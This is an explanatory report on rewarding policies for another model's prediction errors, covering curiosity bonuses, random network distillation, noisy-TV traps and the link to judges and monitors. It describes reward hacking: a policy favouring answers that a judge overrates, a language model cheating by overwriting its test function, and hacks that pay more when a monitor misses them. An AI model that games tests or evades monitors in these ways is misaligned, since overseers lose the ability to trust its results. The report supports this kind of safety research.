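# What happens when a policy is rewarded for another model's prediction errors

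## What does it mean to reward a policy for another model's errors?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Developers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of training language models. Sometimes a fixed rule sets the reward, such as the scoring rule of a video game. In many systems, though, the reward depends partly or wholly on the output of a second learned model, and learned models make mistakes. When a mistake raises the reward, training strengthens the behaviour that led to it.

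Some designers deliberately reward a robot for finding a model's mistakes, because those mistakes show where the model still lacks data and the reward makes the robot explore. In other settings, the effect is unwelcome because the other model is there to grade the policy or catch its misbehaviour, so its mistakes are gaps in supervision. The questions for AI safety are how much the two situations have in common and whether training moves the policy's behaviour towards where supervision is weakest.

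### A robot in a maze

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the standard definitions, and navigating a maze is one of their typical tasks. Take a small robot with a camera that has to find the exit. Its state $s_t$ at step $t$ is what the camera shows, and its action $a_t$ is a turn or a move forward. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the mapping from states to actions, often in the form of a probability for each action. The maze is the environment: it determines which state follows each action, sometimes with an element of chance. After every step the robot receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. The learning algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy so that it collects a larger expected total,

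$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The same scheme covers a language model. There the policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a piece of text.

Now let the reward be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. A robot that turns at random may wander for a very long time before it receives anything to learn from. One remedy is a second model, which takes the current camera image and the chosen action and predicts the next image. A model of this kind, which imitates the environment, is a world model. The robot then earns extra reward wherever the prediction turns out badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the new reward as $r_t = e_t + i_t$, the task reward plus an exploration bonus. For the bonus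 itself, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form

$$i_t = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

in which $f$ is the world model, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually followed, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the general case as a weighted sum of the two rewards. Either weight may be zero, so a robot can also run on the bonus alone.

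The bonus is small in a corridor that the robot has driven down fifty times, because the world model predicts well there, and large behind an unopened door, where it predicts badly. The robot goes through the door, the new images become training data for the world model, the error there falls, and the next unfamiliar place now offers a larger bonus. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) applies this idea to an exploring vehicle. Its world model estimates the hidden situation before and after receiving the sensor readings, and the bonus is proportional to the distance between the two estimates, which are probability distributions.

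In this report, a predictor is any model other than the policy whose output can be wrong and whose errors change the policy's reward. The term covers the world model in this example, as well as judges, which are learned models that score the policy's output, and monitors, which are learned models that flag unwanted behaviour. A judge that gives an essay eight out of ten is in effect predicting the essay's quality, and that prediction can be wrong.

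### Why a prediction goes wrong

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, all of which can occur in one maze. The predictor may have seen too little data, as with the room behind the unopened door. The outcome may be random. If a screen on one wall shows static, for example, no amount of training will make the next frame predictable (researchers call this the noisy television). The predictor may be too limited, either because it lacks necessary information, such as the position of a switch in another room, or because its design is too simple to represent what it must predict. Finally, training may have failed to find a good predictor even though the chosen design allows one.

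A predictor's limits are easy to mistake for randomness in the world. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm moving a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics and aren't random, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that a robot rewarded for the predictor's errors could keep playing with the keys and never try another object.

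A little algebra separates the causes further. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare three predictors for an input $x$ with true outcome $y$. The best prediction that anyone could make from $x$ is $f^*(x)$. The best that the chosen type of model can make is $h^*(x)$, and the prediction of the model that training actually produced is $\hat h(x)$. For a numerical outcome the error is then a sum of gaps:

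$$y - \hat h(x) = \big[y - f^*(x)\big] + \big[f^*(x) - h^*(x)\big] + \big[h^*(x) - \hat h(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error due to randomness. The middle one is the error due to a model type that is too simple, and the last is the error due to scarce data or failed training. The effect of the switch in another room counts as randomness because $f^*$ may use only what $x$ contains, and an unseen switch's effect looks like chance from the camera image alone.

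An exploration bonus is computed from the total error on the left-hand side, and the size of that total does not show which bracket it came from. Burda and colleagues point out that prediction error is a useful guide to unfamiliar places only when it comes from a shortage of data. In practice, all the causes act together. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) recalls that the first version of the method, from 1990, rewarded errors on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with a high error would improve. A 1991 revision rewarded improvements in the predictor instead, because a system rewarded for errors would concentrate on noise or on whatever exceeded the predictor's computing power.

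### Reducible and irreducible error

Reducible error can be removed by collecting more data. Irreducible error remains however much data one collects, because the outcome is random. Researchers call the corresponding kinds of uncertainty epistemic and aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to find out how the coin will land before the toss.

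If the prediction error is reducible, the policy uses up the bonus by collecting it, but if the error is irreducible, the bonus never ends. Caron and colleagues add that a persistent bonus permanently changes the task, since the policy that maximises task reward plus bonus need not be the one that maximises task reward alone.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible error is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves ask what "reducible" means, and show that an extra measurement can separate two groups of cases that had seemed to overlap at random. In the maze, a sensor on the distant switch would similarly separate outcomes that had seemed random. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a disagreement about the error of a model that is too simple. Some researchers count this error as irreducible because infinite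 data would not remove it, while others count it as reducible because a better type of model would. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the two kinds can be cleanly separated once one specifies how the training data is generated.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this condition is essential with a small example. There are two places, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit $J$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations at place 0 are coin flips independent of $J$, while an observation at place 1 equals $J$. If all the training data comes from place 0, the uncertainty about place 1 stays at exactly one bit however much data is collected, but a single observation at place 1 removes it. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where the learner can collect data. Young also works out a noisy version in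 which a small share $\eta$ of the data comes from place 1. The number of samples needed then grows as $1/\eta$, and $n$ samples remove almost none of the uncertainty unless $\eta$ is at least about $1/n$.

This matters for judges and monitors. Suppose a company trains a judge on ordinary answers, and the policy later learns to produce a strange kind of answer that the judge grades incorrectly. Training the judge on a few correctly graded examples of that kind could fix the mistake, even though another hundred thousand ordinary answers might not.

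### How error comes to pay

The simplest arrangement rewards error directly, as the exploration bonus does. The bonus formula measures a distance, so the error is unsigned. A predicted image that is too dark gives the robot the same reward as one that is too bright by the same amount.

A variant replaces the single predictor with several and pays for their disagreement, meaning the variance among their outputs for the same input. With $k$ models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and their average $\bar f$, the bonus of Pathak and colleagues is

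$$i_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert f_j(s_t,a_t) - \bar f(s_t,a_t) \rVert^2 .$$

The formula no longer includes the next state $s_{t+1}$, so disagreement is a substitute for error that can be computed before the action's outcome is known. It rewards the policy where the models differ, even if their average is correct, and gives no reward for a mistake they all share. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses a bonus of this type to train a driving policy without any task reward.

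In red-teaming, the policy is a generator rewarded for writing inputs that make a target model misbehave, so that developers can find the weaknesses before others do. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator that receives a goal and writes a prompt for the target to answer. A language model then judges whether the attack succeeded by answering a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes the reward. For unsafe content, the reward is the average of that probability and the score of a separate moderation model. The generator is rewarded only for the kind of failure sought, so an unsafe answer earns reward but a needless refusal, which is also a failure of the target, does not.

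The generator's reward thus depends on two fallible models, the target and the judge. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply for an unsafe one, the generator gets the same reward as for a real failure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tries both a separate language model and the target itself as the judge. When the target is the judge, its weaknesses affect the reward through both its answers and its grading.

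Error can also pay without anyone intending it, by inflating a score that the policy maximises. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide a judge's score for response $a$ to prompt $x$ into

$$\text{score}(x,a) = q(x,a) + b(x) + e(x,a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is an offset that depends only on the prompt, and $e$ is an error that depends on the response. A judge that is generous to every answer on a given prompt does no harm to the choice among them, because $b$ cancels when one compares two answers. The term $e$ does not cancel. Say a correct answer deserves 7 and the judge underrates it by 1, while a flattering wrong answer deserves 5 and the judge overrates it by 2. The scores are 6 and 7, and training favours the wrong answer.

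The judge made two mistakes in that example, and only the overrating increased the policy's reward. Because the policy learns to give answers that score highly, training makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer. A judge whose errors average out to zero over ordinary answers can therefore still push a policy towards answers the judge overrates. Reward hacking is the general name for getting a high score through flaws in the scoring rather than by doing the task.

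When the other model is a monitor, the policy benefits from missed detections. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train a language model on programming problems where it can cheat by overwriting the function that tests its code. Their monitor is either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, or a second language model that reads the policy's output. When the monitor flags reward hacking, the researchers either penalize the policy or drop the example from training.

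Let a successful hack bring reward $H$, let a flag cost $\lambda$, and let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of hacks that the monitor fails to flag. The expected reward of a hack is

$$H - \lambda(1 - m).$$

Passing the tests earns a reward of 3 in this programming environment. If a flag subtracted 3, a hack would earn $3m$ on average, where $m$ is the fraction of hacks the monitor misses. An honest attempt that succeeds one time in three earns an average of 1, leaving aside false alarms and the small reward for code that merely compiles. Hacking therefore earns more than honest attempts if the monitor misses more than a third of the hacks. $m$ may also change during training, since it depends on how the policy writes its hacks. Some versions may evade the monitor more often than others, and those earn more. Dropping flagged examples has a similar effect, because the policy then learns from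 no hacks except those the monitor missed.

### Retraining and oversight

The maze robot's predictor learns from what the robot finds. Pathak and colleagues likewise train their models and their policy together on the policy's own experience, and *InDRiVE* updates its set of disagreeing models as often as its world model. The bonus for a given place therefore changes over time, and error that the predictor can learn to reduce stops earning reward after enough visits. A frozen predictor's parameters stay fixed while the policy trains, so an error that earns reward once keeps earning it, and the policy can settle on it. Afrin and Shihab analyse a generator with a fixed evaluator, and Wong and colleagues prepare their main monitors before the run begins.

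Habit is only part of the reason for the difference. One step after a world model makes a prediction, the camera automatically provides the right answer. But when a judge overrates an answer, the training run records a high reward, and the mistake surfaces only if a person or some independent check grades the answer again. Retraining a judge or monitor on what the policy finds requires collecting those grades.

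The other property that matters is whether the predictor oversees the policy, meaning that people rely on its output to keep bad behaviour from being rewarded or going unnoticed. A judge or monitor has this role, so its failures let bad behaviour through. A world model does not, because people can still see what the robot is doing just as well when the model fails to predict a corridor. The table applies these distinctions to five common settings.

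| Setting | What pays | Which sign of error pays | Is the predictor retrained on what the policy finds? | Is it an overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-predictor bonus | Distance between prediction and outcome | Either | Yes, throughout the run | No |
| Disagreement bonus | Variance among several predictions | Neither as such; the variance is unsigned and ignores the outcome | Yes, throughout the run | No |
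| Judge | A high score | Overrating only | Usually frozen during the run | Yes |
| Red-teaming generator | A failure of the target, as a judge scores it | Failures of the kind sought, and harmless replies that the judge counts as failures | Target usually frozen while the generator trains | The target is not; the judge oversees the generator's success |
| Monitor | Reward that survives because no flag comes | Missed detections only | Usually frozen during the run | Yes |

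The column on retraining describes common practice, and designers can depart from it. Beutel and colleagues, for instance, mention work that alternates between red-teaming a target and training it on the attacks found. Designers can also change what the last column describes, since the bonus formulas work with any predictor. For example, a designer could use the disagreement among several judges as an exploration bonus. The policy would then get the largest bonus for the answers on which its own overseers are least consistent, so the pressure towards unfamiliar answers and the pressure towards badly supervised ones would be the same.

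## Where do exploration bonuses based on prediction error send an agent?

Schmidhuber's 1990 system for rewarding prediction errors had a controller (the policy, in today's terms) and a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network used the whole history of inputs and actions to predict the next input and reward. The controller received a curiosity reward proportional to the network's error. The designer specified only how to compute this reward, and the learning algorithm determined which actions produced it, so where the controller went depended on the network's errors.

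Schmidhuber's 2005 review of this work reports that world models could improve much faster with data gathered by a curious controller than with data from random actions. In other experiments, curiosity sped up the collection of ordinary task reward. The review assumes that building a world model is worth doing and sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat".

### An agent that predicts its own model's errors

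Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, trained a second network solely to predict where the world model would fail. Their agent has no task. It is a sphere with a camera in a simulated room ten metres square, and it can turn, move forwards and backwards, and push or twist any object it sees within two metres. The room holds one or two objects, such as cones, cylinders and pyramids.

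In the main version, the world model works backwards. It receives the images from before and after an action and has to work out what the action was. The other network, which the researchers call the self-model, receives the last two images and a proposed action $a$. For each of the next $T$ steps it outputs the probability $p_i(c)$ that the world model's error will equal $c$. Adding up the expected errors gives the action a score:

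$$\sigma(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{c} c \, p_i(c).$$

The agent generates 1,000 random candidate actions, gives each a score $\sigma(a)$, and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\sigma(a)}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number. The more error the self-model predicts for an action, the more likely the agent is to take it.

At first the agent seemed to act at random, mostly moving about and rarely touching anything. The world model soon learned to predict the effects of this movement, and its error fell. The error then rose again because the agent had turned to the objects, which are much harder to predict. Haber and colleagues report that the agent had an object in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, against 0.40% for a version that trained the same world model on random actions. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent later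 gathered both objects and handled them together, which raised the error further. It never reached this stage when the self-model predicted only five steps ahead.

The world model benefited, identifying the applied force with 51.1% accuracy on test data full of object handling, against 42.1% for the version trained on random actions. Its accuracy on plain forward motion was only slightly lower (95.3% against 96.0%). But the agent sought out error even when the world model was poorly equipped to learn from it. In one control, the researchers froze the world model's image-processing part at its random starting values. That agent still spent 47.9% of frames with an object, but its world model identified the force with only 33.1% accuracy.

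The agent's attraction to objects came partly from how the researchers set a threshold. In the runs with one object, the self-model predicted only whether the error would exceed 0.28. The researchers had tuned this threshold for attention to objects, so that errors from almost all object handling fell above it and errors from almost all plain movement fell below it. The self-model still had to learn which actions led to an object.

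Some of the available error was also useless. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still regardless of the force, so the world model cannot infer the force from the images. A policy that maximises the world model's error is therefore rewarded for continuing to press. Haber and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a different world model, which predicted a compressed description of the next image, but found it unclear whether the problem had gone away. With that model, 12.8% of frames contained an object.

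### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation (RND) so that the predictor's question always has a definite answer. The method uses two neural networks that both take a game screen $x$ as input and output a list of numbers. The target network $f$ starts with random parameters and never changes. The other network, $g$, learns to copy $f$ on the screens that the agent visits. The exploration bonus is the squared distance between their outputs:

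$$i(x) = \lVert g(x) - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The numbers that $f$ produces have no meaning beyond giving each screen a fixed label, and $g$ tends to get that label right only for screens similar to those in its training data. A large error therefore suggests that the agent has rarely seen anything like the current screen. *CIG* (2026), a paper on a different exploration bonus, points out that RND's signal does not depend on the agent's actions or on any learned model of how the environment behaves. RND's predictor estimates only the output of $f$, not what will happen in the game.

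Before training starts, an agent acting at random plays for a short time to provide initial averages for scaling the screens. Training then repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game.
2. The program rescales every new screen, passes it through both networks and computes the bonus.
3. It divides the bonuses by a running estimate of how much their totals vary.
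4. It estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, once for the task reward and once for the bonus. It adds the two estimates, with double weight on the task reward, and updates the policy.
5. It trains $g$ on about a quarter of the same screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens in the next cycle.

The rescaling in the second step matters because $f$ cannot adapt to its input. If the screens are badly scaled, its outputs may hardly differ between screens and so carry little information. The program therefore subtracts the running average from each pixel, divides by the running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Dividing the bonuses in the third step keeps them on a similar scale across games and during training, so the same settings work throughout.

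The fourth step uses two value estimates, which are learned forecasts of the total reward still to come. The forecast for the task reward stops at the end of the current game, but the forecast for the bonus continues into the next one. Burda and colleagues explain the difference with a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a "game over" ended all her future reward, she might become too cautious, when she actually loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. If the forecast for the task reward also continued into the next game, a policy could exploit it by collecting an easy reward near the start, deliberately losing, and repeating this indefinitely.

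Forecasting the two rewards separately did not help by itself. A single combined forecast did slightly better when both reward totals stopped at the end of the game. Separate forecasts were useful because they allowed different rules for the two rewards, including different discount factors. Raising the discount factor for task reward from 0.99 to 0.999, so that the agent looked further ahead, greatly improved performance, while doing the same for the bonus made it worse.

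RND works only if $g$'s error becomes low on familiar inputs and stays high on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained $g$ on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions while keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for places the agent had visited many times, and the other digit for a place it had rarely visited. $g$'s error on new images of the other digit was lower when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

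In the test, ordinary gradient-based training also did not find a $g$ that copies $f$ perfectly on every possible input. Such a $g$ exists, since $f$ itself is one, and a sufficiently good training method might find it. The bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never seen. The experiment covers only small images of digits, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how evenly the bonus falls in a complicated game.

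Because the bonus falls as $g$ learns, a newly found room helps only if the policy learns to reach it, and to continue from there, before the room stops being rewarding. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games, they withheld a larger share of the data from $g$ to keep it learning at the same pace. With 1,024 games, $g$ trained on only about 3% of the screens, and the average score on Montezuma's Revenge, the game they studied most closely, reached 10,070. The training schedule, as well as the unfamiliarity of a place, therefore affects how long the place keeps attracting the policy.

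### Six Atari games

Burda and colleagues tested RND in 2018 on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and some rewards are hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. They compared RND's bonus with no bonus and with a bonus based on a forward model's prediction error, using the same learning algorithm each time. For a close comparison, they had the forward model predict $f$'s output for the next screen from the current screen and action, and kept the rest of the method the same.

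| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND's advantage was large on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Either bonus was far better than none on Venture, and the bonus made little difference on the other three games. The scores are averages over a few runs, and results on Montezuma's Revenge varied widely between them. Burda and colleagues attribute this variation to early choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

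On Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model bonus did much worse than no bonus at all. The trained agent moved back and forth between two rooms because of sticky actions, a feature of the test that randomly replaces the chosen action with the previous one, with probability 0.25. This prevents agents from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, one extra step determines whether the next screen shows the same room or a different one, and the forward model cannot predict which.

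A short calculation shows why this error persists. Suppose the agent crosses into the next room with probability $p$, and the two possible screens give outputs of $f$ that lie a distance $D$ apart. The forward model minimises its average squared error by predicting the probability-weighted average of the two outputs. That leaves an error of $p(1-p)D^2$, or about $0.19D^2$ if the agent crosses three times out of four. $D$ is large because the two rooms look very different. More training cannot reduce this error, so the agent keeps receiving a large bonus at the doorway after the rest of the level has become predictable. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

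RND computes its bonus after the new screen has arrived, so the randomness of the crossing does not matter. Both rooms are already familiar, and $g$ copies $f$ well on either one. Several other methods instead handle random outcomes by changing the reward, for example by rewarding improvement in the predictor.

Without access to the game's score, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. When also rewarded for score, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, but only occasionally finished it. The level has six locked doors and only four keys, each of which works once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut to save keys for the final two. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them. They conclude that RND handles local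 exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated choices over a long time.

### Contact with dangerous objects

Burda and colleagues also noticed that once an RND agent had obtained all the task reward it could get reliably, it often settled into repeatedly interacting with potentially dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

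They tentatively suggest that dangerous states may be rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones because they are difficult to reach. This fits how the bonus works. If most attempts to stand between two lasers end in death, $g$ trains on few screens of that situation, and its error there can stay high long after its error in the safe rooms has fallen.

In one recorded episode of Montezuma's Revenge, many of the peaks in the bonus came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or passed a difficult obstacle. The largest peak came when it picked up a torch for the first time, so danger was not the only thing that raised the bonus.

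Two other features of the set-up may contribute. The forecast of future bonuses continues past a "game over", so the agent loses less by dying than it otherwise would. A moving skull also produces many slightly different screens, depending on where it and the agent are. Burda and colleagues did not test whether either feature causes the behaviour.

This observation is qualitative, as the paper does not count dangerous contacts or deaths, or compare these agents with ones trained without a bonus once they have nothing left to collect. It shows that agents trained with a novelty bonus can keep taking risks, but not how often this happens or how much of the risk-taking the bonus causes.

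*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) counted deaths, though with a different reward. Its agent explores a small grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. One version earns reward for expected information gain, meaning how much it expects the next observation to change its model of the grid. Over 10,000 steps, this version discovered the most but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to predict its random effects and slipped into the lava. A version rewarded for control over its next position stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

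The ice attracted the agent, and the nearby lava killed it. With RND in Montezuma's Revenge, the dangerous situation itself may have been the source of the bonus. Neither reward directly discouraged the agent from dying, so its safety depended on where the unfamiliar or unpredictable places were.

### What does the RND bonus measure?

A simple measure of familiarity is the number of times $n$ that the agent has visited a state. Older exploration methods give a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which falls at a known rate. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, object that RND's bonus is not clearly tied to visit counts. It is a distance between two network outputs, and how quickly it shrinks depends on the details of training. In a small test, they trained RND repeatedly on the same five states and found that the bonus differed considerably between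 states visited equally often. An agent could therefore prefer one state over another only because its label is harder for $g$ to learn.

Their alternative, random distribution distillation, adds noise to the target. Each time the agent visits state $s$, the method draws a new target value from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best that $g$ can do after $n$ visits is to output the average of the $n$ values it has received. The expected squared distance between that average and the true mean is

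$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\bar f_n(s) - \mu(s)\big)^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The bonus is the squared distance between $g(s)$ and $\mu(s)$, which the program can compute because it created the distribution. With an ideally trained $g$, the bonus would fall as $1/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of visits to $s$. Imperfect training adds error in a real network, so the bonus only approximately tracks visit counts. When $\sigma$ is zero, the method becomes ordinary RND.

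In tests by Fang and colleagues, the new method scored 8,239 on Montezuma's Revenge against 5,494 for RND, and 11,223 against 3,318 on Private Eye. It also did well on simulated robot tasks, including one in which a robot arm pushes an object and RND scored zero. The size of the improvement is uncertain. On Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues had reported 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for the algorithm without a bonus, which scored 0 in the tests by Fang and colleagues, so the two experiments evidently differed in ways that affected the scores. The standard error listed for RND's 5,494 is also 0.0, so it doesn't show how much the runs varied.

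*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another interpretation of RND by comparing it with an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random parameters and train on the same data. The analysis assumes infinitely wide layers, an idealisation that makes training simple enough to solve exactly. Under this assumption, if $f$ and $g$ each have $K$ outputs, half of their average squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance among an ensemble of $K+1$ networks. In a small numerical test, the two quantities came closer together as the networks grew wider. How well the result holds for networks of ordinary width, which learn features of their own during training, is an open question.

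The result helps explain why visit counts fit RND poorly. In the idealised case, the number of visits affects the bonus only until training finishes, because the error on every screen in the training data then reaches zero whether the screen appeared once or a thousand times. On a new screen, the error depends on how similar the screen is to the training data. Some of the unequal bonuses that Fang and colleagues consider a defect could therefore be informative, since a state that resembles many others needs fewer visits of its own.

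The ensemble variance in this theory also depends only on which inputs the networks trained on, not on the correct answers for those inputs. A high RND error thus indicates scarce data, and a model trained for a real task could be right where the error is high or wrong where it is low. Some methods use the same signal as a penalty for leaving familiar data.

Adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward can also worsen results on the task, as *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) finds for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Its method gives the bonus to separate explorer models instead. With RND as the measure of novelty, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.6 to 48.9. Ordinary training with four times as many steps reached 47.3, so extra training could account for part of the gain. With two other measures of novelty, the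 averages were 47.4 and 48.1.

Even a bonus that tracked visits perfectly could lead an agent away from useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or keep the display running and never learn the answer directly. This choice is permanent. The display shows colours chosen at random, and digits that respond to the agent's buttons. The agent already knows the rule that generates them.

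Inspecting the machine is the better way to learn. The agent can still hear the alarm if it rings, and can imitate the display's outputs by following the known rule. Waiting can't replace inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring.

Viteri and colleagues work out which choice maximises each of several exploration rewards. One is a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is how many times the agent has already seen the observation. For any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection, because the running display provides more variety. Another reward is surprise, $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the agent's predictor gave to what the agent then observed. For any discount factor between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises total surprise also skips inspection. The display keeps producing surprise for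 the same reason as the screen of static in the maze, because its colours stay random however well the agent knows the odds. The proofs concern the best possible policies for these rewards, not the results of training, and they do not cover RND.

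## What happens when the error cannot be learned away?

The random display in that proof and the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge both leave a prediction error that training cannot remove. A short calculation shows how much remains.

### A fair coin and a lamp

Let $y$ be an outcome with average value $\mu$, and let $c$ be the prediction. Write the error $y - c$ as $(y - \mu) + (\mu - c)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $y - \mu$ does, which leaves

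$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big] = (\mu - c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

Learning can shrink the first term to zero by moving $c$ to $\mu$. The second term is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the prediction.

Suppose the maze robot can either flip a fair coin, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or press a switch that always lights a lamp, coded 1 for lit. If the model predicts $c$ for the coin, its expected squared error is $(0.5-c)^2 + 0.25$. The best prediction is 0.5, which still leaves a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. If the model predicts $c$ for the lamp, its squared error is $(1-c)^2$, which goes to zero as $c$ approaches 1.

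If the predictor starts at 0.5 for both, the first flip and the first press each earn 0.25, so the policy has no reason at first to prefer the coin. If each press then halves the gap between prediction and truth, the lamp's rewards are 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156 and so on, which never add up to more than a third, while a hundred flips earn 25. An unexplored room may give more reward than the coin for a while, but in a finite maze the learnable errors eventually run out. A policy rewarded only for error therefore ends up flipping the coin.

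*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) further splits the reducible term into two parts by considering many predictors, each trained on different data. The first part is how far their average prediction is from $\mu$, and the second is how much their predictions vary across training sets. An exploring agent should go where the second part is large, since more data would reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error.

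The remaining squared error also depends on the units. If the coin's outcomes were 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, the error would be 25, although the coin would be no less predictable. A squared-error bonus thus favours noise that changes the image a lot. A bonus of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, avoids this dependence on units but still rewards noise. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) points out that even with a perfect predictor, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, which is one bit for a fair coin, so the agent goes wherever entropy is highest.

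### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. They did not notice this problem in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent starts in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from the goal, and can step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns a task reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Without an exploration bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

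The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both of the image descriptions they tried as targets for the predictor. One came from a fixed random network, and the other from a network trained to work out the agent's action from the images before and after it. That training should tend to leave out whatever the agent doesn't control, but it helps little here because the agent changes the channel itself.

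Even so, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough. This may be because the bonus was only part of their reward. An agent that stumbled on the goal also received a reward that the television could not provide. An agent trained on the bonus alone would not have had this second reward to learn from.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a similar trap in an ordinary game, Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves by one side and re-enters. An agent rewarded only for prediction error drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered a sharply smaller share of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

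### Why RND can fail in front of a screen

RND coped with the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge because both possible screens were familiar. It gives a large bonus for white noise, even though its target isn't random, because the input is random and the network wasn't trained on that exact image.

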